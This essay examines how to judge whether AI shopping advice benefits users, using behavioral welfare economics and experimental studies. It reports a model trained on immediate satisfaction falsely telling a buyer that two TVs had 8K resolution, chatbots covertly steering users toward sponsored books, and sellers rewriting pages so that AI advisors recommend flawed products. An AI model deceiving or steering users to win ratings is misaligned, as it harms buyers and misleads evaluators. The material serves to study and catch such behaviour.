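An evaluator can instead wait until people have used the product, then measure how good the experience was. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this experienced utility and distinguish it from decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. They illustrate the difference with a man who has severe amnesia and two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and is as likely to use one toaster as the other, so his choices reveal no preference even though one toaster is clearly worse for him.

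To measure experienced utility, the researcher records how good or bad the person feels from moment to moment, with zero as neutral. Call this *u*(*t*). The total over an episode is

total utility = ∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*

where *v* converts the ratings to a scale on which they can be added up. Kahneman and colleagues derive this formula from three assumptions. Adding neutral time to an episode changes nothing, improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing one part with a better part makes the whole better. A mild discomfort that lasts for hours can therefore outweigh a sharp one that ends quickly.

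People don't remember an episode by adding up how each moment felt. In one experiment, 32 people went through two trials. In one, they held a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more, but when people had to repeat one of the two, 69% chose the longer.

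Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule, which says that people judge an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its end, and mostly ignore how long it lasted. Most of the participants, 21 people, reported that the pain eased during the extra 30 seconds, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 14. If 8.5 was the peak, then under the rule the short trial scores 8.5 and the long one scores (8.5 + 4.4)/2, or about 6.5, so people remember the long trial as less bad. Of these 21 people, 17 chose to repeat the long trial.

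A hotel review written on the way home relies on the same kind of memory, so a pleasant last morning might outweigh several noisy nights in the review. However, the experiments used short episodes, and Kahneman and colleagues offer the findings only as illustrations. An evaluator can rely less on memory by questioning people at random moments while they use the product. Another option is the day reconstruction method, in which people review the previous day one episode at a time. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) discuss this method as an alternative to asking people what they would pay.

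Kahneman and Sugden also give a reason to distrust instructions written beforehand. People underestimate how much they will get used to things, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are focusing on. Someone who compares two pairs of headphones side by side may pay $60 for a difference in sound they would stop noticing within a week.

Experienced utility is a better measure for some products than for others. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where someone has already judged that the experience is what matters. That judgment is plausible for a mattress, but less so for a pension or a dull language course that stays useful for years. *Back to Kahneman* adds that the ratings must capture everything relevant about each moment and that the episode must not depend on other episodes. It argues that episodes meeting these conditions may be hard to find.

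### What a satisfaction rating measures

Most evaluators will not record feelings minute by minute. They will ask users how satisfied they are on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, objects to treating self-reported happiness as a measure of welfare, and his objections apply to these ratings too. He writes the report as

*h* = *R*(*u*, *s*, *E*)

where *h* is the rating, *u* is the person's actual well-being, *s* stands for their sensations and *E* for their circumstances. A higher rating guarantees higher well-being only if *R* rises with *u* and depends on nothing else.

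Circumstances can affect what people are willing to report. A person with a gun to their head will say they are happy if the gunman demands it. Bernheim's milder example is a policy that lowers incomes while encouraging people not to complain. Similarly, if a chatbot asks whether it was helpful at the end of a friendly conversation, some users may say yes out of politeness.

People also have to combine many feelings into one number, and they may do it arbitrarily or leave some out. For example, headphones can sound wonderful but hurt after an hour. It may also be unclear what people are rating. In the e-book study, people in the persuasion group rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for those who used the search page, a statistically significant difference. But they rated their confidence that the book was a good fit at 3.79, compared with 3.85, a difference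 that was not significant. People in the persuasion group seem to have enjoyed the conversation without becoming any surer of the book.

Finally, people decide for themselves what the numbers mean. Suppose they use the middle of the scale, *m*, for whatever they normally expect, *ū*:

*h* = *m* + *u* − *ū*

On a scale from 1 to 7, *m* is 4. A user whose advisor always finds products worth 8 to them will rate each one 4, and so will a user whose advisor always finds products worth 3. After a year, the two advisors will have the same average rating, although the first is much better.

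This last objection is weaker for a short experiment that assigns people to advisors at random, because both groups start with the same expectations on average. But the advice can change those expectations. For example, a product worth 6 to the user gets a rating of 5 if they expected 5, but only 2 if the advisor led them to expect 8. An advisor could therefore raise its later ratings by promising less, without recommending anything better.

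### Judging with hindsight

Overselling has the opposite effect on ratings users give before they know the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small Llama model to give shopping advice. They rewarded one version for satisfaction at the end of the conversation and the other for satisfaction after a simulated outcome. They had 200 people each shop with one of the versions in an invented store. Each person had a requirement, such as a TV with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it.

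| | Trained on immediate satisfaction | Trained on satisfaction after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| "Regret" rate, from choices to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, although the first version gave much worse advice. An earlier model trained the same way as the first version, for example, told the customer that two TVs had 8K resolution when neither did. People's immediate ratings of the second version were correlated with how good their decisions were, but their ratings of the first were not significantly correlated. Immediate ratings were therefore less informative about the version that gave worse advice, which is the kind of advisor a test most needs to catch.

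These buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, but they couldn't tell from this whether a cheaper product met it too. Liang and colleagues' measure of utility includes the price, so a buyer who pays $500 when a suitable TV was available for $400 gets a utility of 400/500, or 0.8. That buyer could still be fully satisfied and keep the TV, and can't fault the advisor for missing the cheaper one without learning that it existed.

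An evaluator with enough money can fix this by letting people try the alternatives. A user could borrow headphones A and B for a week each, then choose between keeping B and keeping A plus $60 in cash. The choice would reflect both the experience and the price difference. This method would still leave out any headphones the evaluator didn't think to include, and it would be impractical for insurance or a holiday.

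Judgments made in hindsight also depend on both luck and the quality of the advice, as with the hiker's insurance. Suppose a traveler has a $300 ticket and a 20% chance of having to cancel, and an advisor recommends paying $40 for the right to a full refund. This is good advice, although most people who follow it will never claim the refund.

The evaluator can correct for this by averaging the amounts gained and lost. Of 100 such travelers, 80 lose $40 each and 20 gain $260 each, so the average gain is $20. This works only with enough users, since a sample of five would contain no cancellations about a third of the time.

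### Later outcomes of real AI advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Some participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and 75% of them later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later. They found no significant lasting benefit compared with casual conversation.

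This design is better than asking people whether they liked the advice, because it has a comparison group and a delay. The result could mean that the advice was no use, that two weeks is too short for a career change to pay off, or that general well-being is too broad a measure to reflect one decision. Well-being is certainly too broad a measure for shopping advice, since even a perfect choice of headphones will hardly change how someone feels about their life.

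Immediate reactions to AI conversations have been a poor guide to their effects in other research too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people felt better while talking to an AI that sought a relationship with them than while talking to one that avoided it, but this benefit shrank with repeated sessions and their psychosocial health did not improve. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing, but the donations of people who had talked to a chatbot were no different from those of people who had talked to a human or received no advice.

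A shop that assigns customers to AI advisors at random could compare complaints as well as returns. Complaints would reveal broken products and false claims about features, because buyers can discover these themselves. They would reveal much less of the steering, because people rarely complain about something they haven't noticed. In the e-book experiment, only 22% of people reported noticing any bias when a chatbot openly tried to persuade them, and 15% did when it hid its intentions.

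## What was best when a user's own choices conflict?

The same person may choose headphones B on a web page that starts with the reviews and headphones A on a page that starts with the prices, even though the options are the same on both pages. An evaluator who uses this person's choices as the ground truth then has two conflicting answers about which headphones were best for them.

Standard economic theory assumes that a person's choices don't conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) worked out what an analyst can still conclude when they do. Their approach ranks one option above another only where the person's choices agree, and leaves the other comparisons open.

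### Options and frames

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *f*). *X* is the set of options, and *f* is the frame, meaning any feature of the presentation that can change what a person picks without changing the options. Examples of frames are the order of a list and a box that the shop has already ticked.

Separating a product from its frame is partly a matter of judgment. An evaluator could treat "B on a page that starts with reviews" and "B on a page that starts with prices" as different products. That would remove the conflict, but it would also make the choices useless as evidence, because each product would exist on only one page. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. Color is part of the product because red headphones stay red whoever picks them, while the order in which the buyer read the page is part of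 the frame because it would not carry over to another chooser.

The evaluator also has to decide which choice situations count as evidence of what is best for the user. Economists call the set of situations that count the welfare-relevant domain.

### The rule

Among the admitted choices, option *x* beats option *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available:

*x* beats *y* if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *f*) for any admitted (*X*, *f*) where *X* contains both

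Here *C*(*X*, *f*) is the set of options the person would be willing to choose from *X* in frame *f*. An option counts as a possible best answer if no other available option beats it.

Suppose the headphone user always buys a pair and makes these choices:

| Pairs on offer | Reviews first | Prices first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | A |
| A and C | C | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A, B and C | B | A |

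The user never picks C when B is available, so B beats C. Neither A nor B beats the other, because the user picks each of them at least once when both are available. When all three are available, an evaluator can mark a recommendation of C as wrong but has to accept either A or B.

B also dominates C, but here the user's choices alone are enough to rule C out. They show that C is a bad recommendation only because B is available. If B sold out, C would be acceptable, since this user picks C over A when the reviews come first.

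The rule can never produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the user were offered all three at once, A would rule out B, B would rule out C and C would rule out A, leaving nothing to pick. But the user does pick something, so at least one of the three claims must be false. The same argument works for a circle of any length.

This proof depends on knowing what the user would pick from the full set. Suppose an evaluator shows only two products at a time, and the user picks A over B, B over C and C over A. These choices form a cycle, so the evaluator can't identify a best product. If the user picks A when all three are offered, the cycle breaks, because C no longer beats A.

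An option may be best for a person even if they never pick it from the full menu. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who buys strawberry jam when there is only one other flavor, whatever it is, but buys nothing when there are thirty. The choices alone don't settle whether buying nothing or buying strawberry is best in the second case, because the shopper chose to buy nothing but prefers strawberry to every alternative when the decision is less overwhelming.

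A bolder rule than this one would have to overrule some of the user's choices. In 2016, Bernheim set three requirements for any ranking of options. The ranking must have no cycles, it must put *x* above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, and it must never imply that a person could have done better than an option they picked in an admitted situation. He reports a proof that only this rule meets all three.

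### Putting the conflict in dollars

The rule can also set bounds on regret. Bernheim gives the example of a man with two football tickets. The lowest price he would accept for them varies with the frame but is always between $50 and $60. Using the tickets is therefore worth $50 to $60 to him, and the analyst doesn't have to pick a figure within that range.

The headphone user's choices in the table would make sense if a quality point were worth $80 to them when the reviews come first and $30 when the prices do. The regret from each recommendation is then:

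| Recommendation | Regret, reviews first | Regret, prices first |
|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $15 |
| C | $50 | $40 |

Recommending C costs the user at least $40 on either page. If a sale cut B's price by $20, the user would choose B on both pages, which would resolve the conflict between A and B.

Bernheim and Rangel give two reasons for an evaluator not to follow whichever choice the user makes more often, even without a sale. First, there are many ways to count choices, and a shop could change the result just by making more pages that start with reviews. Second, people may understand their options best in a frame that is rare.

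Asking the user which page they would rather decide on doesn't settle which choice was best either, because their answer is another choice in another frame. Whatever distorted the original choices may distort this one too.

### When is a choice a mistake?

Admitting more frames can remove verdicts but never add any, because a single choice of *y* over *x* stops *x* from ranking above *y*. If the evaluator admits every choice a user might make under sales pressure or in a hurry, there may be no verdicts left. To get sharper answers, the evaluator has to leave some choices out and needs a good reason for each exclusion.

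A user's choices can conflict because one of them was a mistake. In Bernheim's example, an American in London looks left and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. Stepping into the road doesn't show that the pedestrian wanted to be hit.

Defining a mistake in general is harder. If a mistake is a choice that goes against someone's true preferences, the evaluator needs to know those preferences first. But if the evaluator infers them from the choices that weren't mistakes, the reasoning is circular. Someone who thinks people spend too much on headphones could dismiss every choice of the more expensive pair as a mistake, infer from the remaining choices that users prefer the cheaper pair, and then cite this as proof that choosing the expensive pair was a mistake. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) call this the "circularity trap" in *Behavioral Public Economics*.

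When people's choices conflict, Bernheim asks what they understood instead of what they truly wanted. He separates judgments about things people care about for their own sake from judgments about how to get them. Suppose a woman can take a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears. She wrongly remembers that the yellow box holds bananas, which she likes better than apples, so she takes it. Her taste in fruit is up to her, but she chose the box because of a false belief.

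Even so, the choice may not have been a mistake, because she may also like pears better than apples. It was a mistake only if she would have taken the red box after looking inside both. Bernheim and Taubinsky count a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options when making it and chooses differently in another situation where she understands them.

Regret alone doesn't pass this test. If the woman opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had taken the red one, she may simply have changed her mind. If she says she forgot that the yellow box held pears and would otherwise have taken the red one, she has identified the error. Researchers who ask buyers only whether they regret a purchase can't tell these cases apart.

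Giving in to temptation isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who plans to have salad and then orders pizza may understand both meals well. Many economists would side with the plan, but Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that people might enjoy life more by living in the moment. Without evidence of a misunderstanding, they would count both choices as evidence of what is best for the person and rank neither meal above the other.

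Choices of dominated insurance plans are easier to judge. Bernheim and Taubinsky are willing to infer that someone who chose such a plan misunderstood it, assuming only that people prefer more money to less.

### If one page hides the full price

Suppose the page that put reviews first left out a fee that the shop adds to B and C at checkout, while the other page showed the full prices. If the user didn't know about the fee, the evaluator can exclude the choices made on the page that left it out. On the other page, the user picked A whenever it was available, so A now beats both and becomes the only right recommendation.

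But discarding the choice of B as a mistake also removes the effect of the reviews along with that of the hidden fee. The choice passes the two-part test for a mistake, but the user might have picked B even at the full price after reading the reviews. The evaluator can find out by adding the fee to the first page and asking again. If the user still picks B, A and B are again unranked.

The evaluator also needs evidence that the user didn't know about the fee. Bernheim criticizes a well-known study of sales tax by Chetty, Looney and Kroft on this point. Shoppers bought less when price tags included the tax than when the store added it at the register. Chetty, Looney and Kroft treat the choices shoppers made when the tags left out the tax as mistakes, but their own survey of people leaving the store showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Shoppers may have misunderstood the price because they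 didn't think of the tax at the shelf, or they may have understood it and the new tags made them focus more on what they were giving up.

An evaluator of AI advice can check this fairly cheaply by asking users what total they expect to pay before they see it.

### Is there a true preference to find?

Many behavioral economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends this method as a way to measure welfare, calls it preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, think the preferences this method looks for don't exist. They argue that it pictures a perfectly rational person trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this inner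 person is supposed to think.

One of their examples is an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money. Others received the mug first and could then sell it back. The options were the same for both groups, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It seems irrational for the value to depend on whether students were given the mug first, but that doesn't make $7.12 too high or $3.12 too low. The students knew what a mug was, and better reasoning wouldn't obviously lead them to either number.

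Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes by any reasonable standard, such as paying one energy company more for the same electricity that another sells for less. There is no similar standard for ranking a mug against money, or an apple against a Mars bar.

This is a strong objection to an answer key that claims to know what a perfectly rational user would want. It is a much weaker objection to Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which doesn't require an inner preference. Bernheim doubts that true preferences exist. He thinks people often weigh the different sides of an experience only when they have to choose, and may weigh them differently each time. If one student gave both figures for the mug, Bernheim would conclude that it was worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to that student. Excluding a choice because the buyer was wrong about the price is also a much smaller correction than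 imagining the buyer without any human psychology.

The objection does expose a weakness in the informed-choice standard, which judges advice against what an informed user would choose. Two accurate and complete web pages can lead the same user to different headphones, which leaves no single informed choice to use as the correct answer.

Sugden had already gone further in 2004, when he rejected preference satisfaction as the goal and proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not their preferences are consistent. In a test of AI advice, this standard would count against an advisor that hid good products. But a user who can buy any of the three pairs has the same opportunities whether the advisor recommends B or C, so the standard can't show that C is the worse recommendation. Bernheim and Rangel's approach can, because people whose choices sometimes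 conflict are still consistent about many things. For example, the headphone user wavers between A and B but never takes C over B.

### What choices alone can't show

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that choices alone cannot identify what people prefer. In an example Bernheim and Taubinsky adapt from them, a woman has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she would hate to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, but she would be delighted if someone else gave her all of it. No choice can reveal this, because if she chose to let someone else give her all the money, she would be responsible again.

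Something similar could happen with an AI agent that buys things for people. A user who feels guilty about spending money might always choose A, yet be happier if the agent bought B. The user's choices would make A look like the right answer. Bernheim and Taubinsky reply that the problem goes away if people care only about what they get, not the experience of choosing it. That is probably close to true for most headphone purchases, but it is an assumption, and supporting it takes evidence other than choices, such as what people say when asked.

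Bernheim describes another case in which choices don't show what was best. One economist thinks a shopper picks the most noticeable product among those that are good enough. Another thinks the shopper picks the best product among those that are noticeable enough. Both theories can fit every purchase, because what one economist calls quality, the other can call noticeability. An evaluator who fits a model to purchase data could therefore predict every purchase correctly and still recommend the wrong product.

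Kőszegi and Rabin also showed that, under suitable assumptions, a person's bets on a fair coin can reveal both how they feel about risk and whether they wrongly believe that tails is "due" after a run of heads. This works because the analyst knows the true odds. An evaluator rarely knows the odds that matter for a real purchase, such as how likely this user is to lose a pair of headphones.

Cass Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, objects that Bernheim defers to people too much. He points out that hardly any real purchases are judgments about things people want for their own sake. His example is a car buyer who turns down a $75 safety package with a rear-view camera. She may know what the camera does and still be too optimistic about her driving. Sunstein would presume that informed choices are good for people unless there is strong evidence of harm. This approach is sensible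 for serious dangers, but for headphones it would mostly let evaluators substitute their own tastes for the user's.

### People who choose the same thing either way

To apply Bernheim and Rangel's rule, an evaluator needs to know what each person would choose in several frames, but most records show each person's choice in only one. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how much an analyst can still learn if each person sees one of two frames at random.

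In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40% allow it. When they have to opt out, 65% do. Goldin and Reck assume that the default pushes people in only one direction, so nobody refuses *because* allowing is the default. The customers then fall into three groups:

- 40% allow the use of their data under either policy.
- 35% refuse under either policy.
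- 25% go along with the default.

The first two groups are consistent, and Goldin and Reck assume that these people choose what they prefer. If *Y*₀ is the share who allow it when they must opt in and *Y*₁ is the share when they must opt out, then

share of consistent people who prefer to allow it = *Y*₀ / (*Y*₀ + 1 − *Y*₁)

This is 0.40/0.75, or about 53%. Among all customers, the share who prefer to allow it could be from 40% to 65%, because we can't tell from their choices what the people who followed the default prefer.

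These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the default pushes everyone the same way. Any customers who do the opposite of the default look consistent in the data. Allowing for any number of them widens the range for all customers to between 5% and 100%.

Those who follow the default may not want the same things as everyone else. People who care a lot about a decision are more likely to override a default, and those who prefer one option may care more than those who prefer the other. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found a strong relationship between how sensitive employees were to the default and whether they preferred to join the plan. They suggest adjusting for known differences between people who follow the default and people who don't. An experimenter could also have some people memorize a ten-digit number before choosing, which should make them rely more on the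 default without changing what they want.

However, people can choose consistently and still be wrong. If every page fails to mention that B hurts after an hour, they may choose B on every page. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method can't detect a bias that affects choices the same way in every frame.

### The advisor's conversation is a frame too

An AI advisor affects which options a user considers, the order in which they appear and what the user hears about each one. Its conversation with the user is therefore a frame, just as a web page is. A user who accepts the recommendation is choosing within the advisor's frame.

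A user's acceptance of a recommendation is a poor measure of whether the advice was good. If the evaluator counts that choice as evidence, then under Bernheim and Rangel's rule no other option available to the user can rank above the recommended one, so any advisor that talks the user into its recommendation would pass. If the evaluator excludes the choice, they need other evidence of what was best for the user.

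Suppose an advisor recommends A to a random half of its users and B to the other half. In each group, 70% buy the recommended option and 30% buy the other one. The acceptance rate is the same for both recommendations, although A and B can't both be the better choice for the same person. By Goldin and Reck's reasoning, 30% of users would buy A regardless of the advice, 30% would buy B regardless, and 40% would buy whichever option the advisor recommends. Purchases that go against the advice are therefore better evidence of what users want than purchases that follow it.

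In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of people picked a sponsored book when the chatbot tried to persuade them to, compared with 26.8% when it merely listed those books first. So at least 56% of the people who picked a sponsored book after persuasion would have picked a different book without it. Their choice is therefore very weak evidence that the sponsored book was better for them, though the result doesn't show that it was worse.

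A change of mind after a conversation can also be a good sign. The hiker who wanted the $35 policy didn't know it excluded mountain rescue. If an advisor tells her this and she switches to the $60 policy, her earlier choice is the one to leave out. An evaluator who treated her original choice as ground truth would penalize the advisor for giving her useful information.

The evaluator therefore has to find out why the user's choice changed. Bernheim describes an experiment on financial education that he ran with Ambuehl and Lusardi. They asked people what they would pay for $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days, and what they would pay for a plain promise of $24 in 15 days. The two are worth almost the same, so someone who would pay $22 for the promise and $17 for the investment could lose up to $5 by misjudging the investment. Lessons on compound interest generally moved people's valuations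 in the right direction but didn't improve their decisions overall. People learned from the substance of the lessons but changed their behavior only in response to the motivational parts. A user might likewise learn true facts from an AI advisor but buy the product because of the advisor's enthusiasm.

A quiz can detect an advisor that misinforms people, but it may not detect one that is truthful but one-sided. An advisor could talk at length about B's sound and mention its price once. The user might answer every factual question correctly and still choose B only because of the emphasis. Under Bernheim's definition, this isn't a mistake, since the user understood the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest excluding situations that manipulate people, but they offer no test for manipulation as clear as the one for misunderstanding. If the evaluator can't justify excluding the conversation, A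 and B are unranked for this user.

More neutral conversations can provide some of the missing evidence. Bernheim imagines a worker who saves nothing if left alone, but would save 10% of his income after seeing government ads that show happy retirees on cruise ships and teach him nothing. If an adviser explained the consequences without recommending anything, he would save 8%, and he would choose 10% over saving nothing if those were the only options. The ads therefore leave him better off, even though they persuade him for a bad reason.

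An evaluator could test AI advice in the same way, by letting similar users choose after a conversation that explains the options without recommending any. The conversation can't be perfectly neutral because some product has to come first, so the evaluator should vary the order. If users still tend to pick what the advisor recommended, and can correctly say what it costs and what else they could have bought, their choices support the recommendation independently of the advisor's persuasion. If they pick something else, the evaluator should check whether the advisor misled its own users or told them something important that the neutral conversation left out.

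## Can experts or informed buyers judge on the user's behalf?

Explaining the options neutrally to every user takes a lot of time, and some users won't understand the explanation. Economists often look instead at what people who already understand the products buy for themselves, and assume that everyone else would buy the same if they knew as much. An evaluator can apply the informed-choice standard this way, for example by using pharmacists' own aspirin purchases to estimate what ordinary shoppers would choose if they had a pharmacist's knowledge.

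In 2013, the US pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 of its own, with the same dose and active ingredient, for $1.99. People who paid the extra $4.30 may have been getting something for it, such as more careful manufacturing or the comfort of a familiar name, or they may have been wrong about what they were getting.

### What pharmacists buy

*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) matched the purchase records of US households from 2004 to 2011 with surveys about the shoppers' jobs and their knowledge of painkillers. Pharmacists chose a national brand 9% of the time when they bought a headache remedy, compared with 26% for the average consumer.

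The reasoning behind the comparison uses three dollar amounts. Let *d* be the extra price of the national brand, *b* the extra value that a shopper believes it has, and *t* the extra value it really has for that shopper. The shopper buys the national brand if *b* is at least *d*, but an informed shopper would buy it only if *t* is at least *d*. The regret from a mistaken choice is then

regret = *d* − *t*, if the shopper wrongly buys the national brand

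regret = *t* − *d*, if the shopper wrongly buys the store brand

If Bayer costs $4.30 more than the CVS tablets, someone who believes it is worth $5 more, when it is really worth $1 more, will buy it and lose $3.30.

Nobody can observe *t* directly. If informed shoppers buy fewer national brands than everyone else, we can infer that other people buy too many, but not how much they lose. A pharmacist who turns down Bayer at $4.30 extra shows only that *t* is below $4.30. To estimate *t* more precisely, the analyst has to observe the price difference at which pharmacists switch, or use a statistical model. Bronnenberg and colleagues used a model to estimate that making everyone as informed as a pharmacist or physician would raise consumer surplus by 4% of spending on headache remedies, if prices stayed the same. Americans spent about $2.9 billion a year on the products in the study, so the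 gain would be roughly $115 million a year.

Pharmacists may also differ from other shoppers in ways unrelated to knowledge, so the researchers compared people who shopped at the same chain, in the same area and in the same quarter of the year, and adjusted for income, age and other household characteristics. After these adjustments, pharmacists and physicians still bought store brands 15 percentage points more often than similar shoppers outside health care. Higher incomes can't explain this, because richer households buy fewer store brands. Free samples at work can't either, because the effect of occupation was still sizable among people who weren't employed.

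Health workers were no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda, so thrift alone doesn't explain the gap either. Among shoppers who could name every active ingredient and were sure that store brands were safe, occupation made little difference. This is strong evidence that knowledge accounts for most of the gap.

Chefs showed a similar pattern for salt, sugar and baking soda. National brands made up 23% of their purchases, compared with 40% for the average consumer, and the gap was still 12 points after adjusting for demographics. But across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef lowered the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. So an answer key based on experts' purchases would usually count a recommendation of Bayer aspirin as wrong, but not every recommendation of an expensive brand.

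An informed buyer, in this sense, knows more than what the label says. Bronnenberg and colleagues note that a pharmacist also knows which facts matter and how to use them. An advisor that tells a shopper the active ingredient may therefore not enable them to choose as a pharmacist would.

### When the experts want something different

The method assumes that experts know more than other people but have the same preferences. This is plausible for painkillers. Well-informed shoppers had much the same preferences as everyone else for features the researchers could observe, such as tablets or caplets. If physicians' tastes are unusual, they probably care more than most people about the quality of medicine, yet they still buy the cheaper version.

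This argument works in reverse when experts buy the more expensive product. A chef who pays extra for a national brand may be able to taste a difference that most people can't. The purchase records therefore can't show whether the small average effect for food means that the brands are worth their price to everyone, or that chefs' sensitive palates offset the effect of their better knowledge.

The assumption probably fails for headphones. Suppose a sound engineer would pay $70 for each extra point of quality and the user would pay $20. The engineer chooses B. The user could learn everything the engineer knows about drivers and frequency response and still not hear much difference, so B would be a $30 mistake for them. If they trained for years until they could hear it, their informed choice might be B, but the training would have changed them as a listener, and they asked for advice that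 suits them now.

Sugary drinks are an even harder case. In a 2019 study of soda taxes, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky defined the best amount of soda for a person as what they would drink if they had, in the words of *Designing a just soda tax*, "the knowledge of a nutritionist and perfect self-control". Comparing nutritionists with other people can help estimate the effect of knowledge, as with the pharmacists. But people who never liked soda or who care a lot about their health may be more likely to become nutritionists, so the comparison may overstate that effect. This is less of a problem with pharmacists, since few people choose that job because they dislike Bayer.

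No profession has perfect self-control, so the self-control part of the standard has to rest on other evidence, such as people's own reports that they drink more soda than they should. It also requires judging that the cautious choice is the right one, which Bernheim and Taubinsky were unwilling to do for the salad and the pizza. Taubinsky is an author of both works, so even one economist's writings don't give an evaluator a single rule for temptation. A grocery assistant could reasonably tell a user how much sugar is in a case of cola, but nutritionists' purchases don't show whether it should also recommend a smaller case.

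The standard also fails if information changes how well the product works. Suppose a woman believes that Bayer relieves her headaches better, and this belief gives her extra relief worth $5 to her. She pays $4.30 extra and comes out 70 cents ahead. If an advisor tells her that the tablets are equivalent, she may lose both the belief and the extra relief. She then buys the CVS tablets, which is the informed choice, and is 70 cents worse off than before. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't handle this case, and that it is a real concern because brands are known to have placebo effects. With only 70 cents at stake, most people would still want the advisor to tell them the truth, but they would want it because they value honesty, not because it improves their headache relief.

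Evaluators can inform ordinary buyers directly instead of borrowing an expert's tastes. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders (2020), in *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium*, ran blind taste tests in grocery stores, comparing store brands of ice cream, yogurt and cookies with national ones. Beforehand, 44% of participants predicted that they would choose the store brand, according to Chicago Booth Review's *If you give people objective product information, will they switch?* (2017). In the test, 72% did. In their later shopping, participants' preferences shifted toward the store brands, though the effect faded slowly, apparently as people forgot.

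The answer key reflects these shoppers' own tastes rather than a chef's. However, a blind test leaves out any pleasure that comes from the brand itself, which is the placebo problem again. It also can't be used for insurance, and it costs far more than looking up what pharmacists buy.

### Labels written for a test

In most tests of AI advice, researchers or annotators read about the products and label how well each one fits a request, instead of using experts' purchases or taste tests. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *SafeGEO*, a study of sellers who rewrite their web pages so that AI systems will recommend their products. They wrote 600 shopping queries by hand, 100 in each of six categories: headphones, office chairs, air purifiers, baby monitors, carry-on backpacks and AI tools that transcribe meetings.

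ChatGPT's shopping feature then found about 20 candidate products for each query, along with product pages, reviews and other sources. A second model, GPT-5.5, split each query into hard requirements and softer preferences and checked every product against the sources. For example, one user who takes long flights needs headphones that fit a budget, have at least 30 hours of battery life and connect to two devices at once. The user would also prefer them to be comfortable and have decent microphones. One candidate meets every requirement except battery life.

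Wen and colleagues rank every product that meets all the hard requirements above every product that misses one. Within each group, they rank by a utility score:

*U* = *ακ* + (1 − *α*) × [sum over preferences *j* of *w*ⱼ*g*ⱼ] − *λR*

Here *κ* is the share of hard requirements the product meets, *g*ⱼ is how well it fits preference *j* on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w*ⱼ is the weight on that preference. The penalty *R* covers problems such as missing evidence or safety concerns, and *α* and *λ* set how much each part counts.

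Two people who had not worked on the dataset then labeled 60 of the cases without seeing GPT-5.5's answers.

| What the two people judged | How often they agreed |
|---|---|
| What the hard requirements were | 100% |
| Whether a product met a requirement | 76.7% |
| Which of two products was better for the user | 78.1% |
| Which product was best overall | 91.7% |

The annotators easily identified the requirements in the queries. They disagreed more often about whether a product met them, mostly because the sources were inconclusive. For example, one page may give a battery life of 30 hours with noise canceling off, and another may give the same figure without mentioning noise canceling. In such cases "unknown" may be the only correct label. An advisor that recommends a baby monitor as encrypted when no source confirms it has given bad advice, even if the monitor turns out to be encrypted.

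The two annotators agreed on which product was better in 78.1% of pairs, but random guessing would have produced agreement in half of them. If each pair has a right order, and both annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, each is right about 87% of the time and puts roughly one pair in eight in the wrong order. That error rate matters a great deal in a test that compares two fairly good advisors.

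The weights on comfort and microphones matter much less for the study's main result. The researchers rewrote seller pages to promote 1,800 flawed products, 97.4% of which failed at least one hard requirement and so were unsuitable whatever the weights. The model Gemma 4 31B put the flawed product among its top three recommendations in 3.4% of cases when the pages were truthful, and in 80% of cases on average when they were misleading.

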